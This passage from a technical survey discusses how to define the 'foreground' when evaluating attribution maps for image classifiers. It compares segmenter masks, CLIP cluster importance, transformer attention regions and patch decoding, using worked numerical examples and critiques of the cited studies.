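Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the attribution map puts 50 units on the first, 30 on the second and 20 elsewhere. The detector's confidence is 0.7 for the first dog and 0.3 for the second, which is partly hidden. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, both dogs count as foreground, and the foreground's share of the attribution is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.35, the second dog becomes background and the share falls to 0.5, although the classifier and the map are the same.

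"Foreground" also has its own meaning in segmentation research. Zhang, Li and colleagues use it for countable things such as dogs and cats, and use "background" for what the field calls "stuff", such as sky and buildings. Data sets for training detectors label only the countable things, but ImageNet has classes such as "seashore" and "valley", which name stuff. A detector prompted with "seashore" may well return nothing, or a box around an object on the beach.

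### SAM 3 and segmenters without a prompt

Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) replaces the two models with one. Its prompt is a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image, or both. It returns a separate mask for every matching object, so the researcher still has to merge the masks. Its training data cover 4 million distinct concepts, and Meta reports that it is twice as accurate as earlier systems at this kind of segmentation.

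*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the change from SAM 2 to SAM 3 as a move from spatial to semantic prompts. The result used to depend on where the user clicked or drew a box, but with SAM 3 it depends on how well the model connects the words with the picture, so the wording matters more.

SAM 3 also decides separately whether the prompted thing is in the image. It gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the concept and gives the whole image a presence score (*CoCo-SAM3*, 2026). The presence score should help when the prompted object is absent and a detector might otherwise box the nearest match. But *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that a mistakenly low score can block every detection for many concepts, such as transparent objects, that one part of SAM 3 does respond to. The paper proposes UNVEIL, which trains a copy of that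 part together with a new presence decision. UNVEIL accepts prompts for shadows, mirrors and salient objects, and can return "none". A researcher could use such a tool to add an object's shadow, which the CLEVR-XAI masks leave out, to the foreground.

Other segmenters take no prompt. BiRefNet, introduced in *Bilateral Reference for High-Resolution Dichotomous Image Segmentation* (2024), assigns every pixel to the foreground or background without labeling the objects. Zheng, Fan and colleagues describe the aim in *BiRefNet-V2* (2026) as a pixel-accurate separation that preserves thin filaments and sharp edges. They report the best results to date on 13 test sets, some of which consist of camouflaged objects.

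If the model takes no prompt, the user doesn't have to choose wording and can't name an object that is absent from the image. But the mask is then the same whichever class is being explained. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the explanations of "dog" and "sofa" would have the same foreground, which can't be right for both.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) makes the most thorough use of such masks to diagnose a model. It studies CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with the name of every class and picks the most similar one.

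Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) is an attribution method for versions of CLIP that are vision transformers. It uses K-means to cluster the image patches by the similarity of the tokens CLIP computes for them. One cluster might cover a swan, another the water and a third the sky. CCI then blocks each cluster in turn by setting the raw attention scores for its patches to minus infinity in every layer and head, before softmax converts the scores to weights. The blocked patches get zero weight, and the weights of the other patches grow so that the total is still 1. CLIP therefore processes the image as if the blocked patches did not exist, and CCI does not have to replace them with grey or blurred pixels.

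If $s$ is the similarity between the image and the class name, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster is its share of the total drop:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Every patch in the cluster receives the value $w_k$. Suppose the similarity to "swan" is 0.30 and falls to 0.24 without the swan, 0.27 without the water and 0.29 without the sky. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

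Agarwal and colleagues tested the maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, half a per cent of the image at a time, and tracking CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the accuracy curve. The area was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the best earlier method.

They investigated why CLIP makes mistakes by computing a CCI map for the wrongly predicted class and making a foreground mask with Grounded SAM. They then measured the map's IoU with the foreground mask and with its complement, the background. An error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven depending on which overlap is larger. For foreground-driven errors, they also gave the true and predicted class names to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked whether the two classes look alike. If GPT-4o says they do, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion,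 such as a chimpanzee classified as a siamang, another ape.

The labels depend on the threshold the researcher applies to the map, and Agarwal and colleagues do not give one. Suppose that in the swan picture the swan covers 20 of the 196 patches, the water 100 and the sky 76. If the threshold keeps only the strongest cluster, the region matches the swan exactly and the decision is labelled foreground-driven. If it also keeps the water, the region's IoU is 20/120 (0.17) with the foreground and 100/196 (0.51) with the background, so the decision is labelled background-driven.

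The comparison also favours small objects, because a region has to be large to have a high IoU with a large background. A region with 5 patches on the swan and 10 on the water has an IoU of 5/30 (0.17) with the foreground but only 10/181 (0.06) with the background. It would count as foreground-driven even though two thirds of it is water.

### How many errors come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs that an earlier group had divided into an easy part and a hard part with less typical backgrounds. CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard part had served as evidence that it relies on backgrounds. By their count, though, backgrounds drive only 6.7% of errors on CounterAnimals and 9.1% on ImageNet, while fine-grained confusions make up 60.4% and 46.6%, respectively.

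These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all images. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, so fine-grained confusions could not account for 60.4% of the images. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the background-driven share of errors is nearly the same for both, 6.23% and 7.26%. But CLIP made more errors on the hard images, so background-driven errors rise from 2.0% of the easy images to 3.4% of the hard ones.

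Their conclusion still holds after this correction. The error rate is 14.5 points higher on the hard part, and background-driven errors account for about 1.4 of those points. If the labels are right, most of the gap has some other cause.

They then built a larger test set, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 backgrounds each. Varying the size, viewpoint and position as well brought the total to 396,000 images, which would be impractical to annotate by hand. The table shows the results for the same version of CLIP. The last column is the product of the two before it.

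| Images | Misclassified | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimals, easy | 32.1% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| CounterAnimals, hard | 46.6% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| COVAR, object made smaller | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

When the object is small, the background causes an error in a quarter of all images. For example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track at its original size, but when Agarwal and colleagues shrank the elephant, the map moved to the surroundings and the prediction became "freight car".

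### What the prompt counts as foreground

All these figures depend on the prompt used to produce the masks, "<class name>, foreground objects". Agarwal and colleagues added the last two words so that the mask would include distracting objects. In one ImageNet photograph, CLIP's map lies on a bucket that is not the labelled object. Their prompt makes the bucket part of the foreground, so the error counts as foreground-driven. With the class name alone, the bucket would have been background, and the same error with the same map would have counted as background-driven.

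The choice of prompt would change whether an error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven only when the map lies on a second object, such as the bucket, or the squirrel in another example. When CLIP mistakes a chimpanzee for a siamang and the map lies on the animal's face, the error is foreground-driven with either prompt. When it predicts "croquet ball" because of a grassy field, the error is background-driven with either prompt, since grass is neither the labelled object nor any other object.

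The published figures give a rough idea of how many errors this could affect. On ImageNet, 9.1% of errors are background-driven and 46.6% are fine-grained confusions. The remaining 44% or so are foreground-driven but involve classes that do not look alike, and Agarwal and colleagues name distracting objects as one cause of these. If a second object caused all of them, prompting with the class name alone would raise the background-driven share from 9% to about 53% on ImageNet, and from 7% to about 40% on CounterAnimals. The true increases are probably a good deal smaller, because the map can also lie on the right object when the prediction is far off.

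Which prompt is better depends on the question. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know whether scenery misleads CLIP, and a bucket is not scenery, so it belongs in their foreground. For testing whether CLIP used the labelled object, the class name alone is the better prompt, because a classifier that relies on the bucket has not used the object. The claim that the background causes 9% of errors is true only if "background" means scenery.

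### How good the masks are

Agarwal and colleagues compared their masks with the human annotations of ImageNet-S on 12,419 images and found an average IoU of 0.93. This is high compared with the range of 70% to 90% that Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* cites for SAM in earlier benchmarks. The agreement suggests that on ordinary ImageNet photographs the pipeline can replace a human annotator when the aim is to compute an average over many images.

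However, an average of 0.93 doesn't rule out complete failures. The average would be the same if the pipeline reproduced 93% of the masks perfectly and missed the object altogether in the rest, leaving about 870 images with a useless foreground. Diagnosing errors depends on the masks for images CLIP got wrong, and an image that is hard for CLIP may also be hard for a detector. For CounterAnimals, Agarwal and colleagues show only example masks, including a good outline of a largely hidden animal.

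If the ImageNet-S annotators marked only the labelled object, any other object, such as a bucket, that the words "foreground objects" added to the mask would have lowered the IoU. Given the reported figure, either few of these photographs contain a prominent second object, or those two words often make no difference to the mask.

Missing an object distorts the scores more than outlining it imprecisely. When the foreground is empty, the attribution share is 0 for any map, foreground focus is undefined (0/0), and every error counts as background-driven under the IoU rule. Small objects are particularly easy to miss. Missed objects may therefore inflate the background-driven share in the last row of the table, where the object is small and the share is highest, although the elephant example shows that at least some of the effect is real. Excluding images with empty masks avoids the problem but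 removes the hardest images from the average.

The opposite problem is that the prompted object may be absent from the image. This arises mainly from the choice between the true and the predicted class, which differ only when the model is wrong. In that case, prompting with the true class helps measure how far the model relied on the object actually present, while prompting with the predicted class helps check whether anything in the image could have justified the answer. The railway picture contains an African elephant but no freight car, so a detector prompted with "freight car" may return nothing, or it may box the elephant or a piece of track.

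Prompting with the predicted class is least reliable for background-driven errors, because the predicted object is often missing from the image. For fine-grained confusions, the choice between predicted and true class hardly matters. If a chimpanzee is misclassified as a siamang, a detector prompted with "siamang" will probably still box the chimpanzee. Agarwal and colleagues write only "class name" in their prompt, but they call the masks ground truth, which suggests they used the true class. A researcher with unlabelled images must prompt with the predicted class or leave out the class name.

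### When the attribution map chooses the mask

Some researchers use the classifier's own attribution map to choose the mask. This requires no class name, but the foreground then depends on the classifier.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, needed to isolate the main object in each image before measuring which of its properties help to recognise it. Their system, the Humanoid Vision Engine, first divides the picture into masks with a segmentation model that uses no labels. It then computes a Grad-CAM map, keeps the pixels above the map's median, and scores each mask by how much of it those pixels cover:

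$$S_k=\frac{|M_k\cap A|}{|M_k|}$$

Here $M_k$ is a mask and $A$ is the set of pixels above the median. The mask with the highest score becomes the foreground. Ge and colleagues call this score IoU, but it divides by the area of the mask instead of the union of the mask and $A$, which favors small masks. Suppose a dog covers 12,000 pixels of a 224×224 image, 10,000 of them above the median, and a leaf beside it covers 2,000 pixels, all above the median. The leaf scores 1 and the dog 0.83, so the leaf becomes the foreground. With true IoU, the dog would score 0.37 and the leaf 0.08.

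The masks cover stuff as well as objects, so this procedure could also select the water around a boat. That would be a fault in a system meant to isolate the object, but useful information for someone studying the classifier.

Other hybrids use the attribution map to prompt the segmenter directly. In *SAM-Sode*, Tan, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain a detector of bacteria, which are so small that Integrated Gradients gives scattered dots and Grad-CAM fills the whole box. They pass each high-attribution point to SAM 3 with the detector's predicted box, repeat this on ten random crops around the bacterium, and keep the area common to all ten masks. They then keep a point only if the rectangle around its mask overlaps well enough with the annotated box and the pixels inside the mask differ clearly in brightness from the rest of the box.

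The resulting maps follow the outlines of the bacteria, and bright spots in the corners of the boxes disappear. Tan and colleagues regard those spots as false signals. But one filter compares the mask with a human annotation and the other measures contrast in the photograph. Neither involves the detector, so if it did use something in the corner of the box, the procedure would remove the evidence. Tan and colleagues compare the new maps with the originals only through example pictures, in which the new maps look tidier. They did not remove the selected pixels to see whether the detector still found the bacterium, so it is unclear whether the maps also became more accurate.

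Somani and Prasad work on weakly supervised segmentation, which produces masks from a classifier trained only on image labels. They combine the maps from several attribution methods, giving more weight to maps that are concentrated and agree with the others. They then give SAM 2 points with high values in the combined map as foreground and points from the lowest tenth as background. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the resulting masks had a mean IoU of 78.4% with the annotations, close to the 79.4% of a segmentation model trained on full masks.

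They say this success "hinged on SAM's ability to correct and extend the noisy cues". They compared the maps with SAM 2's masks to measure how much correction the maps needed. Coverage is the fraction of the mask that the map includes, and spill is the fraction of the map that lies outside the mask. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the mask on average, and the superpixel-based methods LIME and SHAP often had a spill of 30% or more. If the same map also prompts the mask, even these figures can overstate the map's accuracy, because the mask then tends to follow the map.

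Somani and Prasad also argue that SAM 2 alone does not account for the quality of the masks, since the combined map gave masks at least 5 points better than any single attribution method did with the same segmenter. This shows that better prompts lead to better outlines, but not that the classifier used what lies inside the outline. In one of their examples, a map that highlights only a bird's belly may be faithful to the classifier, and SAM 2's task is to extend it to the whole bird. A second classifier that relied on the beak could end up with the same outline, losing the maps' evidence that the classifiers use different parts.

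### Outlines that nobody tested

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VISIONLOGIC*, also show clean outlines but don't use them in the test. Their method explains a classifier through the features that enter its last layer. For each image, they add up the features' contributions, largest first, until the sum reproduces the original prediction. The median number of features needed is three for a vision transformer and one for ResNet50. Each feature counts as active if its value passes a threshold set from training images of the same class.

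To find what in the image activates a feature, the method computes a Grad-CAM map for the feature instead of the class. It draws boxes round the areas above 60% of the map's maximum, blurs everything inside them and checks whether the feature is still active. If it is, the method lowers the cut-off in steps of 5 points, down to 10%. If the feature is still active at 10%, the search starts again with Score-CAM, another attribution method. The explanation is the first set of boxes whose blurring switches the feature off. In a sample of 100 images per model, the search succeeded for 274 of 276 features in the transformer and for 116 of 129 in ResNet50.

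The figures also contain coloured silhouettes, such as a squirrel's tail or a fox's ears. To make them, Geng and colleagues colour the part of the accepted boxes that BiRefNet marks as foreground. They do not test whether blurring this smaller region still switches the feature off, because the relevant evidence may include the object's contours or surroundings, which the mask excludes.

Testing the boxes makes sense because a blur in the exact shape of a fox's ears would still show that shape. This is also a reason not to treat the silhouette as the evidence. If the feature depends on the edge between the ear and the sky, the coloured ear shows only one side of that edge. Sometimes the boxes pass the test but contain nothing that BiRefNet classifies as foreground, so the figure has no silhouette.

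The boxes locate the evidence only loosely. The median accepted region covers 24% of the image for the transformer and 46% for ResNet50. In ResNet50, blurring a region that large often disables a feature wherever the region lies. When Geng and colleagues ran the same search with randomly placed rectangles of about the same area, they still switched off 105 of the 129 features, compared with 116 using the guided boxes.

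Geng and colleagues also tested with 465 participants whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. On a task with huskies and wolves, participants who had studied the explanations were 25% more accurate than those who had seen none. The explanations showed only boxes, so this result, too, is evidence for the boxes and not for the segmenter's outlines.

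## The area the model itself attends to

An attention-based foreground comes from the classifier under study. A vision transformer computes attention weights for every image it processes, so a researcher can take the patches with the highest weights as the foreground. This requires no annotator, second model or class name, so it also works where none of these is available, such as on X-rays from a new scanner. The region can contain anything the model relies on heavily, even a source tag like those in the horse photographs.

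An explanation is about one particular model, and a network trained without labels was never given the human category "dog". It isn't obvious, then, why a person's outline of the dog should be the standard for explaining what that network does.

### From attention weights to a region

The best-known procedure comes from DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels that Caron and colleagues published in 2021. (The detector Grounding DINO is unrelated.) The researcher takes the class token's attention to the patches in the last layer, sorts the patches by weight and keeps the highest ones until they hold 60% of the total. If $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the sorted weights, scaled to add up to 1, the foreground is the first $m$ patches, where $m$ is the smallest number for which

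$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_{(i)}\ge 0.6$$

For example, an image might have ten patches, five of them on the object:

| Rank | Location | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Object | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Object | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Background | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 5 | Object | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 6 | Object | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 7 | Background | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Background | 0.05 | 0.95 |
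| 9 | Background | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 10 | Background | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Three patches hold only 0.58, so the rule adds a fourth, which brings the total to 0.69, and stops. The foreground then contains three of the five object patches and one background patch, so its IoU with the object is 3/6, or 0.5.

The size of the region depends on how concentrated the attention is, not on the object's size. If a typical transformer weighted all 196 patches equally, the rule would keep 118 of them. If one patch held 60% of the weight, the rule would keep only that patch.

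A last-layer map also leaves out everything that happened in earlier layers. By then each patch token has drawn information from other patches, so a high weight on one patch may reflect something that came from another. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, accounts for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, write the recursion as follows. Let $A_h^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, in which row $i$ holds the weights with which token $i$ draws on all the tokens. With $H$ heads,

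$$\mathcal{A}^{(l)}=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(l)},\qquad \tilde{\mathcal{A}}^{(l)}=\mathcal{A}^{(l)}\,\tilde{\mathcal{A}}^{(l-1)},\qquad \tilde{\mathcal{A}}^{(0)}=I$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which adds the new information to each token's previous content. The class token's row of the final matrix gives a score for each patch.

Suppose a transformer has two layers. In the first layer, patch A attends only to patch B, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to patch A. The last-layer map highlights only A, but rollout gives A and B equal scores because A's token contains information from both after the first layer.

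Xue and colleagues use rollout inside a classifier. Their model compares patch tokens with learned prototypes, such as a typical bird's head, and bases the class score on the similarities. When they built such a classifier on a transformer in the usual way, the prototypes often matched the background. To prevent this, they compute rollout scores up to the second-to-last layer and keep the $K$ patches with the highest scores. They exclude the other patches from the last layer and from the comparison with the part prototypes. Of 196 patches, they keep 81 for birds and dogs and 121 for cars, which fill more of the picture.

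Accuracy was little help in choosing $K$. In tests of the smallest model with $K$ from 64 to 144 patches, accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 82.3% on birds and between 87.9% and 88.5% on cars, even though the foreground grew from a third of the image to nearly three quarters. A fixed $K$ also gives a distant bird the same number of patches as a close-up.

### Regions from self-supervised features

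A related approach uses the content of the patch tokens. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, tends to give the patches of one object similar tokens, so a researcher can look for the object by dividing the patches into two groups. TokenCut, a method from 2022, links the patches according to the similarity of their tokens and looks for the division into groups $P$ and $Q$ with the lowest normalised cut:

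$$\mathrm{Ncut}(P,Q)=\frac{C(P,Q)}{C(P,V)}+\frac{C(P,Q)}{C(Q,V)}$$

Here $C$ is the total strength of the links between two sets, and $V$ is the set of all patches. The value is low when the links between the groups are weak compared with all the links each group has.

The cut does not determine which group is the object. TokenCut finds an approximate cut by computing a vector with one value per patch, and it chooses the group that contains the most extreme value as the object. FOUND, published in 2023, starts with the background. It takes the patch that receives the least attention, adds the patches similar to it, and treats everything else as a first estimate of the foreground.

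*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) trains a foreground gate as part of a classifier that first predicts named attributes of a bird, such as the colour of its throat, using a separate attention map for each body part. The gate is a small network that gives each patch token a value between 0 and 1, and a value near zero suppresses that patch in all of the maps. The tokens come from DINOv3, a later model in the DINO family, whose weights stay fixed.

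One version of the gate learns from annotated boxes. Another learns from a foreground that Ramachandram computes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which an image's patch tokens vary. For each image, he takes the component most concentrated in the centre. Attention for a body part peaked within one patch of its annotated position in 52.2% of cases with the box version and 70.4% with the PCA version. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 89.0% and 88.9% respectively.

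Ramachandram explains this result by the PCA foreground fitting the bird more tightly than a box does. This is plausible, but the box version used cropped images and the PCA version used full ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the foreground. Both versions also learned from annotated body-part positions, and without those the PCA version's figure was only 8.0%.

He also had to train the gate and the attention maps at a tenth of the final classifier's learning rate. Otherwise the gate drifted towards the same value everywhere while the classifier learned shortcuts. Training a model to classify evidently doesn't push it towards the object's outline, even when its features contain that outline.

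These methods show which area a model attends to only when the features come from that model. Using DINOv3 to mark the foreground for a ResNet50 introduces a second model, just as using a segmenter does.

### How well the regions match objects

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) applied the 60% rule to every layer of six transformers with the same design but different training. Two learned from labels or captions (an ordinary classifier and CLIP), two learned to recognise altered copies of the same image (DINO and MoCo), and two learned to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE and BEiT). The paper compared the resulting regions with annotated masks for about 5,300 photographs and reported the IoU of the best head in each layer.

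In all six models, the IoU stopped rising between the third and sixth of the twelve layers. After that, the self-supervised models' attention maps mostly continued to match the object, and MoCo, MAE and BEiT produced maps comparable to DINO's. In the ordinary classifier and CLIP, the IoU fell sharply around the middle of the network. Their later attention maps consist largely of a few isolated high-weight patches that recur across heads and layers and have no apparent connection to the object.

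The usual procedure uses attention from the last layer, so it works worst for models trained with labels, the ones researchers most often want to explain. Attention from an earlier layer would match the object better, but several more layers process the class token after that. The published IoUs are also somewhat inflated, because finding the best head requires the annotated masks that this view is supposed to make unnecessary.

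CLIP's IoU rose strongly in the last layer when Walmer and colleagues averaged the attention of all the patch tokens instead of using the class token's.

In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) try to improve the match through training. They start from DINOv2, DINO's successor, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output, and add two training objectives based on a random box in each image. In the first, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, and the student receives the whole image but uses only the heads with the most attention inside the box. In the second, the teacher receives the image with the box masked, and the student uses the heads with the most attention outside it.

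They then average the last layer's attention across all heads and keep the patches whose weight is above the mean. In the ten-patch example, this rule selects the same four patches as the 60% rule. The table shows the mean IoU with annotated masks on 4,276 ImageNet images.

| Model size | DINOv2 | With both new objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Large | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| Giant | 63.4% | 67.6% |

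The new objectives help at every size, but the smallest model still has the best match. They lowered the large model's classification accuracy by about one point. Agarwal and colleagues' pipeline, which combines a detector and a segmenter, had an average IoU of 0.93 on other ImageNet images. The tests differ in their details, but the gap is too wide for those differences to fully explain it.

A supporter of this view can reply that the attention region isn't meant to match the object, since a region that always matched the annotation would add no information to it. But a low IoU is as ambiguous as a low attribution share, because either the model or the map may be the cause.

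### Attention weights and contributions

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's content enters the class token. It doesn't determine what that content does to the class score. In one head of one layer, the class token receives

$$\sum_i a_i\,W x_i$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of patch $i$, $x_i$ is its token and $W$ is a learned matrix. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.5, and its transformed content would raise the score for "dog" by 0.1 at full weight. It contributes 0.05. Another patch has a weight of 0.1 and content worth 3, so it contributes 0.3, six times as much. A third may have content worth −2 and lower the score, but its attention weight is still positive. Rollout multiplies the weights and leaves out $W$ altogether, so it has the same problem. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights may be an unreliable indicator, although they build their mask from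 them.

Walmer and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with DINO by giving each ImageNet image the label of the training images with the most similar final class tokens. The ordinary classifier reached 83.8% accuracy and DINO 76.1%, although DINO's late attention maps match the object much better. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the ordinary classifier have finished processing the scene and are preparing the final decision. If so, a map from the last layer shows little about where in the image the evidence was.

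Attention maps can also contain artefacts. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues traced isolated spots of high attention to a few patch tokens with unusually large values, mostly in plain areas of background. The model appears to use these tokens to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and the spots largely disappeared.

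A single artefact can greatly reduce the overlap between the object and a region chosen by the 60% rule. In the ten-patch example, suppose the weakest background patch rises from 0.02 to 0.51 and every other weight halves. The artefact and the strongest object patch now total 0.64, so the region contains only those two patches. Its IoU with the object falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, even though the relative weights of the other nine patches haven't changed. A rule that always keeps four patches would still include three from the object.

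Nozawa and colleagues found artefacts in a classifier trained on labels (DeiT III), CLIP and DINOv2, but clearer maps in DINOv2 with registers. However, registers don't always prevent artefacts. When Nozawa and colleagues used only the second of their two objectives to train a model with registers, a strong spot appeared in the top-left corner of its average map. Subtracting a fixed pattern wouldn't always help either, because the isolated patches in Walmer and colleagues' models appear in different places for different images.

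Images with several objects pose a different problem, because an attention map is the same for every class. Nozawa and colleagues show a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, in which every head of the DINOv2 model attended at least partly to the box. After training with their two objectives, some heads attended mainly to single doughnuts and one to the box. The objects can then be separated, but someone still has to match heads to classes. In their own test on images with several objects, Nozawa and colleagues count all annotated objects as one foreground, so they don't need this step.

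### What a patch token contains

Even if the attention weights were reliable, a foreground made of patches would rely on each token describing its own part of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this on photographs of birds and faces labelled with attributes of particular parts, such as a black bill. They divided each object into parts automatically, then trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts from the tokens of just one. If each token described only its own part, the head's tokens would predict the colour of the bill well and the wing's tokens would predict it badly. Part specificity is the difference in mean average precision between predictions from the right part's tokens and predictions from the wrong parts' tokens.

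A low value could also mean that the attributes actually occur together, as when birds with black bills tend to have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore measured specificity in two ways. In late masking, the model processes the whole image, and the researcher selects the part's tokens at the end. In early masking, each part can use only its own patches in every layer, so information from the rest of the image cannot reach it.

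| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as the right one. Early masking raised specificity in all seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested both ways. Specificity rose fourfold to fifteenfold on faces. They describe the increase on birds as about threefold, but the ratios range from 1.2 to 3.7 with a median of 2.1, so the evidence for birds is weaker than they suggest.

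High attention on a bird's head is poor evidence that the model used the head, because the token at that position may also carry the colour of the wing. However, the experiment measures leakage between parts of one object, not between object and background. It also shows only that a linear classifier can extract the leaked information, which the model's own classification head might not use.

Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each one separately, which takes about twice as much computation. They tested it on chest X-rays by checking whether the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. It did in 76% of cases on average for the best version, compared with 58% for a one-stage model. But another version that separated the parts just as strictly reached only 56%. The measure counts any overlap,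 however small, and the best version's training method tends to produce the largest parts, so their size may explain some of its lead.

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines patch decoding, another way to get a map from patch tokens. The researcher applies the classification head to each patch token as if it were the class token. In a photo of an elephant, each patch's score for "elephant" becomes its value in the map. Many researchers expect the elephant's patches to score highest. To test this, Schaffer and colleagues used annotated masks to count the images in which the object's average score was higher than the background's.

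| Model | Images in which the object scored higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (ordinary classifier) | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 (classifier) | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 (classifier) | 1.4% |

For 19 of 25 classifiers, the foreground scored higher than the background in more than two thirds of images, as expected, but for four it did so in fewer than 15%. All 26 CLIP-type models had inverted maps, with the background scoring higher in at least 77% of images. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the inverted maps of the four classifiers, and DeiT-S is simply a smaller version of DeiT-B.

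An accurate model can have an inverted map because the class token receives each patch's content only after the layer has multiplied it by a matrix. In the simplest case the matrix is a single number $\alpha$. To contribute +6 to the class token, a patch can hold +3 with $\alpha=2$, or −3 with $\alpha=-2$. The class score is the same either way, but the patch's own score has the opposite sign. Schaffer and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer that classifies as well as possible. Its outputs are identical for every positive $\alpha$ and every $\alpha\le-1$, but its maps are on average correct when $\alpha$ is positive and inverted when $\alpha\le-1$. Since training uses only the outputs, these solutions have the same training loss. In experiments with small transformers, changing only the random seed sometimes led to opposite maps.

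Earlier researchers treated CLIP's inverted maps as a defect. Li and colleagues (2023) attributed them to attention between unrelated regions, and several groups proposed changes to the last attention block. Schaffer and colleagues respond that CLIP's training doesn't require a correct map, so the inversion may not be a defect.

Consistently inverted maps can still be used to choose a foreground if their sign is reversed. For CLIP-B/16, this would put the object above the background in about 98% of images. But discovering that the sign is wrong requires annotated masks, and neither sign works well for DINOv2-L/14 with registers. These results also don't apply directly to attention weights, which could still be highest on the object in a model with inverted patch scores.

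### When attention is also the explanation

The attention region can't be used to test the attention map it came from. If a researcher treats attention as attribution and measures the attribution share of the 60% region, the share will be at least 0.6 for any image and any model, because the rule adds patches until they hold 60% of the attention. The foreground focus is also guaranteed to be at least 1. In the ten-patch example, the region has a share of 0.69 on 40% of the patches, which gives a focus of 1.7. The comparison is informative if the attribution map comes from a different method, such as Integrated Gradients. Even then, a high share shows only that two calculations on the same model agree, not that either is right.

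The circularity is harder to spot when the foreground is built into the model. Xue and colleagues show that their part prototypes match birds' heads and dogs' bellies, while those of earlier methods often match the background. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the mask removes more than half of the patches from the comparison. Accuracy stays stable across values of $K$, which shows that a network trained with such a mask does not need those patches in the last layer, but an ordinary transformer may still depend on them. Even in the masked network, the remaining tokens receive information from the whole image in every earlier layer, so information from the excluded patches could still reach the prototypes.

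## The pixels on which the model's output depends

On the fourth view, the foreground is whatever region the model's output depends on. The region need not be an object or have a name. Researchers test whether a patch affects the class score by ablating it, because attention weights don't show this.

This choice of foreground suits a researcher who doesn't know in advance what the model uses. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) looked for the regions a classifier needed to recognise trains. In one photograph, the region included the tracks, which the five other methods they compared also highlighted. Most training photographs of trains also show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to use both. An annotator asked to mark the train, or a segmenter prompted with "train", would leave out the tracks. Finding these pixels also doesn't require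 attention weights, and some methods use only the model's outputs, so they work on any classifier.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for the image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the image that keeps the pixels in region $S$ and replaces all the others with some fill, such as black. $S$ is a sufficient region if

$$f(x_S)=f(x)$$

The whole image is always sufficient, so the definition needs a further condition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) calls $S$ a minimal sufficient pixel set if $S$ is sufficient and no smaller set within it is. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest sufficient set, because a region elsewhere in the image may be sufficient with fewer pixels.

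$S$ is necessary if removing it changes the answer. With $\bar S$ for all the pixels outside $S$,

$$f(x_{\bar S})\neq f(x)$$

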